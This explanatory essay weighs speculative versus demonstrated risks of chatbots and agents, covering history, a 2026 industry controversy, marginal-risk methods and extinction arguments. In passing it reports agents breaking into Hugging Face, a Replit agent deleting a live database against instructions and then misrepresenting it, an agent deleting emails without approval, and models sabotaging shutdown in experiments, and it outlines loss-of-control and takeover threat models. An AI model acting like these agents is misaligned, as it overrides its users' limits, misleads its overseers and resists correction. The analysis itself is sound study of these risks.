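# Do chatbots and language models threaten society? Speculative risks and demonstrated harms

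## What language models are and why people call them a threat

Language models are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to write, answer questions and produce computer code. They power ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, scientists, executives, politicians and journalists have warned that such systems could cause harm ranging from the death of a single user to human extinction. Other scientists and journalists regard the most serious warnings as exaggerated, misdirected or self-serving. The disagreement arises partly because people use the same words for different systems and different kinds of harm.

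### Models, chatbots and agents

The first stage of building a language model is called pretraining. Developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and feed it text. At each point the network predicts the next word or word fragment, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of predictions the network learns grammar, facts, styles and patterns of argument, because these all improve its predictions. The finished model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Pretraining rewards probable text, which is not always true, so a model can present false statements as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations.

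A chatbot is a language model built to converse with users. After pretraining, developers train the model on sample conversations and ratings of its answers so that it replies to a message instead of continuing its text.

An agent is a language model with tools and a goal. When the model writes a command, such as an instruction to search the web or run a program, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another command. This loop can run for hours without a human approving each step.

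The difference between chatbots and agents matters because a chatbot only produces text, so any harm it does passes through a person, who can still doubt what they read. For example, someone may follow bad medical advice or believe a fraudulent letter that a criminal used a chatbot to write. An agent can delete files, spend money or enter another company's computers before anyone has read its output, so protection has to come from limits on its tools and from people or programs that monitor it.

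In practice the same model often does both jobs. In the interview *OpenAI*, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT as a consumer product, told Kantrowitz that OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's separate Chat and Work modes. Agents have improved quickly. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier.

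ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Fry. Google and Meta each claim about a billion or more monthly users for Gemini and Meta AI, but The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives reasons to treat company counts with caution. Monthly counts include people who use an assistant only once a month, and both Gemini and Meta AI are built into products that people already used, such as Android phones and WhatsApp. In May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million monthly users for Gemini, the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million, using the same method for every app. It estimated about 245 million for Anthropic's Claude. Many people use more than one assistant, so adding the figures would count them more than once.

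Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, a fault that affected only one in a million each week would affect about 1,200 people a week. A great many of the 1.2 billion will also fall ill, lose money or die in any given week for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

### Harm, risk and what is under threat

Harm is damage that has already happened to people, property or institutions, while risk is possible future damage, judged by how likely and how severe it is. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish dangers of AI that are already causing documented harms from those that remain uncertain but could be severe. Criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent is a documented harm, although Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or serious the cases are. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way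 to regain it, is mostly an uncertain danger.

The report by Bengio and colleagues sorts dangers by cause into malicious use (or misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm), malfunctions, and "systemic" effects such as changes in the labour market. Dangers can also be sorted by whether they threaten individuals, institutions or human survival. A pensioner who sends money to a cloned voice is an individual victim. At the institutional level, the mathematician Terence Tao has warned that AI is discouraging mathematicians from collaborating and sharing information, a concern that Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* discusses alongside extinction. This could damage mathematics as a field without hurting any individual mathematician. Evidence does not carry over easily from one level to another. Ten thousand fraud cases would be little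 evidence on whether AI could kill everyone, and refuting every extinction scenario would not cast doubt on the fraud cases.

Commentators nevertheless mix up the levels, partly because the terms are ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad routes that experts fear, people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. It also notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control over society. Two people can therefore quote the same p(doom), slang for a personal estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, but mean different outcomes.

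### From ELIZA to the extinction statement

The oldest worry about chatbots concerns the people who use them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and applied a stock rule to them. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family, and it might turn a statement of feeling into a question. The program had learned nothing and stored almost nothing about the world, but people confided in it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

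The reaction disturbed him, and he became one of computing's sternest critics. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes his warning against the "reckless anthropomorphization of the computer", or treating a machine like a person. ELIZA is evidence that a program needs no intelligence to win a user's trust, so the danger that people will believe or rely on a chatbot too much does not depend on how capable it is.

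The fear of extinction has other sources. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, traces it through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's public warnings. Both had in mind a future machine with greater general intelligence than people, not chatbots.

Language models first caused public alarm in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company published a small version with about 120 million parameters and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion. Some researchers praised the caution, but others complained that OpenAI was advertising its model by calling it dangerous, and that secrecy kept independent scientists from checking the claim.

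OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November 2019, while outside groups studied possible misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Two graduate students built their own copy of the full model and put it online in August, before OpenAI had released the original. When OpenAI published the last version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That finding is limited, because nine months is a short time, generated text is hard to spot, and few people had the best version for most of the period. GPT-2 became an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, and OpenAI cannot recall them. For its successor, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the parameters private and sold access instead. Developers have argued about whether to release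 parameters ever since.

ChatGPT brought the subject to a mass audience, and in May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about it. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from A.I." should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The statement gave no mechanism, date or probability, which made it easier for people with quite different fears to sign but also left critics with little to test.

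One of them, a scholar at UMass Boston's Applied Ethics Center, replied in *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a Scientific American essay from the same period. He called the comparison absurd because COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably more than 200,000, while AI was nowhere near able to do such damage. Past death tolls don't rebut a warning about future risk, which is what the signatories had given. His other argument did address that risk. In a thought experiment he discussed, an AI asked to get a table at a popular restaurant shuts down the phone network and the traffic lights to keep other diners away. He objected that existing systems could not plan such intermediate steps and had no access to the infrastructure. That was a fair description in 2023. Agents now plan and carry out long chains of steps, so the objection about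 planning has lost most of its force, while the one about access depends on what people connect the agents to. His own concern was that people who leave their judgments to algorithms will slowly lose the ability to make them, and agents don't make that concern any weaker.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on the social network X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Earlier events had made people more receptive to such warnings. In July OpenAI's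 agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development.

Coxon's case was narrower than many headlines. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, but not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

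The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave similar warnings, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected nine from current and former insiders. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* quoted an Anthropic employee who wrote in a company chat that Coxon had only said publicly what they had all been saying. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly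 agreed.

Critics answered within days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) distinguished what people inside the AI companies believe from whether it is true, which the news coverage had conflated. Coxon had spent about three years inside the companies and could testify to the beliefs, but Marcus saw no special expertise on whether they were true. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over the world, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human, and he had never seen anyone do so carefully. He accepted that AI already does harm and carries many risks. His argument puts the burden of proof on those who predict extinction but does not show that extinction is impossible.

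The Los Angeles Times columnist blamed people for the summer's incidents. He argued that the agents had not escaped anyone's control, because their developers had switched off safeguards or left them to run unattended. He quoted Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who also blamed the humans for failing to build safe tests. His argument is a good corrective to stories about machines with minds of their own, but it is less reassuring than he intended, because negligent supervision is one way people could lose control of an agent.

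Not everyone inside the industry shared the alarm. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian summary of BBC reporting, describes current and former staff of OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who responded to the warnings with "Lol". Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that end in human deaths. Nobody quoted on either side took a representative poll of AI researchers, so the quotations show that the companies' staff are divided, but not in what proportion.

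Most people in this debate belong to one or more of four camps. Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton fear extinction and want much stronger precautions before AI improves further. A second group, which includes the Los Angeles Times columnist, wants attention on present harms, such as job losses and the environmental damage from data centres, and thinks talk of extinction distracts from them. A third group sees AI as an ordinary technology, useful and flawed like earlier ones, and thinks its dangers come from the people who deploy it. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* takes roughly this view and adds that a language model has no mind with which to decide to kill anyone. An agent can run a destructive command without a mind, however. The fourth group suspects that the warnings are marketing. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*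 (2026), Richard Seymour treats them as a claim that the industry's work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary records the related suspicion that executives want regulation that would favour their own companies. Seymour also belongs to the second camp, since he complains that the extinction story hides real damage, and an executive could sincerely fear extinction while profiting from saying so.

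## How to tell a speculative claim from a demonstrated harm

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so readers have to judge it by the evidence. A speculative claim rests on argument or extrapolation, with no observed case of the harm. A demonstrated harm is a documented one, with good evidence that a language model contributed to it. These labels describe the state of the evidence, not importance, since a speculative claim may turn out to be true and a demonstrated harm may be rare or slight. Many claims about language models fall in between because they have some kinds of evidence but lack others.

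### Five questions to ask of a claim

1. Has anyone described a mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from the model to the damage?
2. Has a test shown that models have the capability the mechanism requires?
3. Does a model help more than the best alternative?
4. Is there a documented case in which a model contributed?
5. Does anyone know how often this happens?

Critics can check a claim more closely when it includes a mechanism, the steps by which the harm would happen. They can examine each step in the claim that fraudsters copy a young man's voice from a video, telephone his grandmother and ask for bail money, but "AI could wipe us out" includes no steps to examine. Long mechanisms need more support than short ones, because every step has to work. If ten independent steps each have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the whole chain has only about a 35 per cent chance.

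Tests show what a model can do under particular conditions, so they can overstate or understate the danger it poses elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". A model may look more capable than it is because it reaches the right answers on a multiple-choice test through shortcuts. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which could hide a danger. Scoring also introduces errors. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in research on misbehaving models, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) had language models judge which answers in a fixed set were "misaligned", roughly meaning harmful or hostile to people. The rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent when they changed only the judge and the treatment of borderline scores.

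A chatbot's accurate answer about a poison is less alarming if the same answer is in a library book. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

A documented case counts as a demonstrated harm only if there is evidence that the model made a difference. If a fraudster used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter that would have deceived the victim anyway, the model contributed little. A lack of documented cases is also hard to interpret, because companies choose what to disclose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause.

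One well-documented case proves that a harm can happen. To learn how common the harm is, researchers need a count of cases, the number of users and the base rate, which is how often the same thing happens in the relevant population anyway.

The five questions cover different kinds of support, and a claim need not pass them in order. Doctors had strong statistics linking cigarettes to lung cancer long before they could trace how smoke damages a cell. For biological weapons made with a chatbot's help, researchers have described a detailed mechanism and run controlled trials, but there is no public record of an attack that a model made possible.

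In studies of model behaviour, Gupta and colleagues separate evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour causes, and why it behaves that way. A study can provide evidence of why a model behaves as it does without evidence of what that behaviour causes. How much evidence is enough also depends on what people want to do with it. Gupta and colleagues think a behaviour seen only in tests can justify monitoring, while evidence of real consequences makes a stronger case for restricting a product.

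### Marginal risk

The third question has a more exact form. The definition of risk in an international safety standard, quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), combines probability with severity but gives no formula. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with the best alternative, is then:

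Marginal risk = severity × (probability of harm with the model − probability of harm without it)

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A criminal gang attempts a fraud that would cost its victim €1 million. The gang has a 10 per cent chance of success without a language model and a 12 per cent chance with one. The marginal risk is €1 million × 0.02, or €20,000. The total risk is €120,000, so blaming the model for all of it would exaggerate its contribution sixfold.

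Suppose that 100 gangs could run this fraud before, and that the model makes it easy enough for 200 more to join. For each newcomer the probability without the model was zero, so each adds €120,000 in expected losses. The newcomers account for €24 million of extra expected losses and the original gangs for only €2 million. An experiment that measured how much the model helped experienced fraudsters would miss most of the damage. The change in expected losses can also be negative, if banks use the same models to catch frauds that would otherwise have succeeded. If a model makes each fraud costlier as well as more likely, one has to calculate the total risk with and without the model and subtract.

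An increase in risk should be stated in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5 per cent rise in fatal heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 per cent rise in fatal shark attacks.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that multiplying probability by severity can class an extreme harm as a minimal risk if the harm is very unlikely. One alternative is to give severity priority over probability. Multiplication can also overstate a risk. If someone guesses that there is a 1 per cent chance of AI killing all 8 billion people, the product is 80 million expected deaths, which far exceeds every documented harm even though nobody has measured the 1 per cent. In such cases, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that analysts use other tools for expressing uncertainty instead of asking experts only for a probability.

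It is harder to decide what "without the model" means, since it could mean a world without language models or a world with every model except the new one. AI developers choose different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and a baseline that keeps moving can hide a rise in total risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten successive models each raise the probability of some attack by one percentage point. Each release looks nearly harmless compared with the one before, but together they raise the probability by ten points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore objects to comparing a new model with every model already available, since many of those lack adequate safeguards, and suggests comparing it with standard tools such as internet searches.

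*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts first estimate a risk without language models, using historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimate how much the models add. This suits cyberattacks, which have a long history, but not dangers like loss of control, which have no precedent without AI. For these dangers, the probability without AI is zero in the formula, so the marginal risk equals the total risk, and analysts have no historical data from which to estimate it.

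The most detailed guide to marginal risk concerns misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wrote it for open-weight models, including those that generate images. An analyst following it takes six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
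3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not on its own show that open models have increased the danger.

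"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of open models for two threats. It rates the risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because hackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. It rates the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But there were real victims, and people can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, after which someone without any skill can run it on a laptop.

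Later evidence counts against the first of these judgments. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups linked to governments were actively using AI in cyber operations, and that an agent in one competition had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. This evidence covers AI in general, so it does not show how much open models add to the threat. But it undermines an assumption Kapoor and colleagues listed under their sixth step, that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

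They acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over.

### How published lists go wrong

Several authors have sorted the dangers of AI by the evidence for them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) includes a table with two levels. Level 1, "observable", contains worker displacement, amplified bias and concentrated power. Level 2, "speculative", contains a misaligned superintelligence, whose aims conflict with human ones, and recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. The table lists the current impact of both as "None observed". El Louadi concludes that governments should focus on Level 1 and that talk of Level 2 distracts them from it.

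The table's first row lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as the current impact of worker displacement. A job at risk is one that somebody may lose later, so the figure is a projection. To be an observation, it would have to count jobs already lost because of AI. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment and only some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Another Level 1 entry, that four firms control 90 per cent of computing power, describes the present, but a large market share is not in itself a harm, and a further argument is needed to show who suffers from it.

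El Louadi's entry on self-improvement is weaker now than when he wrote it. He argued that people had devised every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025, and that experiments in self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. Models therefore help to build their successors, which is part of the process he called unobserved. The full process would also require each new model to speed up the development of the next without people directing the work, and there is no public record of that.

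One of the measurements behind this entry is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the test it relied on has a maximum score. El Louadi compared the industry's research spending, which he put at $52 billion in 2020 and a projected $250 billion in 2025, with progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The annual gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, which he took as a sign of diminishing returns. But the best models were already at about 90 per cent, so they could not have gained another 16 points however much they improved.

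The table's entry on misalignment is correct but uninformative. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody could have observed a misaligned one, and the entry would read the same whether the danger was imaginary or some years away. El Louadi replies that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. That is true only to the extent that an explosion could have happened in those years, and for most of that time no computer could write a useful program.

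He places ordinary difficulties with alignment in Level 1, and these are now documented in cases that include the break-in at Hugging Face. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) recounts two smaller cases. In one, an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database while changes were forbidden, affecting records on more than 1,200 executives and companies, and then misrepresented some of what it had done. In the other, a safety researcher at Meta reported that an agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting her emails although she had told it to wait for approval. Agents can evidently do damage against instructions, but it would take much more evidence to show that a more capable system would want to harm people.

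Laboratory results need the same caution. In one experiment that Gupta and colleagues discuss, some models sabotaged the mechanism for shutting them down even when the prompt told them to allow it. Other researchers examined the setup and traced much of this apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. The experiment did not show that the models wanted to survive, but the sabotage was real, and a system that resists being shut down is a problem whatever the reason.

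*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a second list. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing a bill on the safety of the largest models in September 2024. Their report takes two groups of risks from the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. The evidence of harm was clear and established for scams, sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent, bias, unreliable answers and violations of privacy. It was "unclear but growing" for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control.

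The two lists differ on jobs, which El Louadi calls observable and Bommasani and colleagues put in the uncertain group in the California report. On the evidence available in 2025, the California report was right. The lists also differ on the most extreme danger, although less than it seems. El Louadi asks whether the catastrophe has happened. Bommasani and colleagues also count signs that might precede it, such as models that exploit loopholes in their objectives or can detect when someone is testing them. They describe these effects as currently benign but say they could foreshadow future harm. Readers need the first kind of list to learn what has already gone wrong and the second to decide what to prepare for.

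"Growing" is still vague, because the amount of evidence can increase without the kind of evidence changing. Ten more experiments on loss of control would only add evidence of the same kind. The evidence on hacking did change in kind, from demonstrations of what models could do to attacks by real criminals, so a current list would have to move hacking into the established group. Any such list needs a date because new evidence can change where a risk belongs.

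### The dispute over the burden of proof

Governments often have to decide before they can answer the five questions. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The best systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly and laws can take years to pass. If governments act early, they may adopt ineffective or harmful rules. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer damage that rules could have prevented. Companies also know things about their systems that outsiders do not, so useful evidence may not reach the people who need it.

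The dilemma does not settle who should have to prove their case. In the debate over the Californian bill, several members of Congress put the burden on supporters of regulation, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood how much risk AI adds compared with earlier computer systems.

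Casper and colleagues reply that industries have used such demands to gain time. They compare the congressional letter with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony that Congress should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and with a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Without the names, a reader can hardly tell which text is about AI. They also point out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies.

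The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the congressional letter did so. By 1965 there were large studies of smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who asked for more evidence were dismissing what already existed. Nobody has comparable statistics on AI and human extinction. Early research on global warming is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it. The comparison is also selective, because it includes dangers that proved real and leaves out alarms that proved false. Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons about transparency from the same two industries, but say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives.

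The same paper argues more convincingly that evidence of harm is likely to be incomplete. Researchers study what they can measure, companies pay for much of the research, and unprecedented harms leave no record before they occur. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986. The successful flights had helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. The California report adds that people did not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one could do enormous damage. But that prediction rested on well-tested physics, and no theory of similar strength predicts how a superintelligent machine would behave.

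Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and cost little. They list 15 process rules. By February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. Several governments, including those of China and the United States, have since begun to introduce more.

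The case against acting on weak evidence is strongest when the action would impose large losses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask what people would think if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years. People would want reasons before they changed their plans. A government that restricts open-weight models imposes losses on their users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it owes those users a justification that does not rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject. This demand hardly affects incident reporting, but it is a serious obstacle to a pause in AI development, such as the one Bernie Sanders wants.

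Defenders of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

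The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every course of action carries some risk. Applied to AI, it would forbid releasing a model that might help a terrorist and also forbid a ban that might delay a cure. People think the principle gives guidance, he says, only because they look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. Sunstein doesn't object to spending money on unlikely disasters, as people do when they buy insurance. His argument also doesn't show that the risks on each side are equal. Society can recover from a delayed medicine but not from extinction, so someone who believes extinction is a realistic possibility still has a reason to lean towards caution. But they have to state that reason and explain why they think extinction is realistic, because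 the principle alone doesn't justify caution.

European Union case law, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), allows governments to restrict a product when studies are inconclusive, provided that real harm to public health remains likely should the risk materialise. The restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory. A government can therefore act without proof, but it needs more than the bare possibility of harm.

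Gupta and colleagues respond to Casper and colleagues and accept much of their argument. They agree that preliminary findings can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But they object to describing uncertain evidence as settled, which they think wastes the limited resources for safety work and damages the field's credibility. Under their rule, a legislator could vote for compulsory incident reports because some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but could not tell voters that scientists have found a machine that wants to live.

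## The arguments that language models could destroy or disempower humanity

Most warnings of catastrophe from AI rest on one of four arguments. Models might help people make weapons of mass destruction, pursue goals that nobody gave them, speed up AI research until nobody can check the results, or gradually take over the work and decisions that give people influence. Each argument could be right even if the others are wrong. The danger from weapons is mostly mass death, whereas a gradual loss of influence could leave everyone alive but with no say in anything important.

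All four arguments concern systems more capable than those of early 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published at that time, Amodei describes "powerful AI" that would surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

### Weapons for people who lack the skill

Amodei's argument about weapons starts from the rarity of mass murderers with scientific training.

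1. Killing very large numbers of people takes both a motive and the ability.
2. Few people have both. Someone able to make a plague usually has years of training and a career to lose, while most people who want to kill indiscriminately lack the skill.
3. A capable model could guide a person of average ability through the whole process and help to correct mistakes.
4. Among millions of users, sooner or later someone will have the motive.

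He concludes that there is a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions within a few years of such models becoming available. He worries most about biology because pathogens spread by themselves, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for whole populations.

History gives some support to the claim that motive and ability rarely occur together. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both to a degree, and killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had planned to spray the sarin, but its members instead pierced plastic bags with umbrella tips and let the liquid leak onto the train floors, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The article suggests that a model good at logistics might have helped the cult avoid this mistake.

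Sceptics can point to a figure in the same article, that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, so evidently very few people with the skill to carry out such an attack want to. Amodei agrees, but he fears people who have a motive and no skill, and the number of peaceful biologists is not evidence about them.

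A better objection, which Amodei himself rates highest, is that these people may not want a biological weapon even if a model can help them make one. Making it would take months of patient work, and the weapon might infect its maker and would be hard to aim at chosen victims. Many violent people act on impulse or on military fantasies, and laboratory work satisfies neither. Amodei replies that this is flimsy protection because motives change, some terrorists are patient (he mentions the 9/11 hijackers), and a rare motive "only has to materialize once". That is a good reason to expect an attempt, though not necessarily a successful one.

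Researchers have tested whether models can guide novices through laboratory work, with mixed results. Nobody has tested the premise about motive, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The lack of attacks so far is weak evidence against the risk, because capable models have not existed for long.

Even an attack that killed millions would leave most of humanity alive. Amodei thinks "mirror life" could be worse. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and scientists may one day be able to build bacteria from the mirror-image versions. The enzymes that break down living matter might be unable to digest these bacteria, which in the worst case would crowd out all other life. A group of scientists judged in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks a far more capable model could shorten that time, but it is very uncertain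 whether anyone can make such bacteria and how they would behave.

### Goals that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, argue that AI could kill everyone without any person wanting it to. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced in 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and contributed to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that sets out much of the same case.

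1. AI will not stop at the human level, and companies are trying to build systems far beyond it.
2. A system that capable will very probably behave as if it has goals, choosing whatever actions lead to particular outcomes.
3. Developers train these systems instead of designing them, and training does not reliably produce the goals they intended.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a system with the wrong goals will resist correction and take what it needs.
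5. There is no safe rehearsal. Developers can test only weaker systems, and the tests may not carry over to the first one that could kill everyone.

Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food and ended up with people who drink calorie-free sweeteners. Nobody could have predicted those sweeteners from the process that produced the taste for them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to be similarly odd and not to include human survival.

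If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* argues that the AI would most likely use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own, and that people would die as a side effect. Bostrom made the same point in 2003 with the example of a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns the planet into paper-clip factories. The book compares AI with rockets to explain the danger of having no rehearsal, according to UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025). About 30 per cent of new types of rocket explode on their first flight, however thoroughly engineers have tested the parts, but the engineers can then build another.

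The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to such scenarios in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), a reply to a blogger who is much more pessimistic about AI. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker thinks they depend on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate and on assuming a machine obsessed with one goal. The first objection fails because the paper-clip scenario doesn't require a drive to dominate. The machine would resist being switched off simply because it can't make paper clips when it is off.

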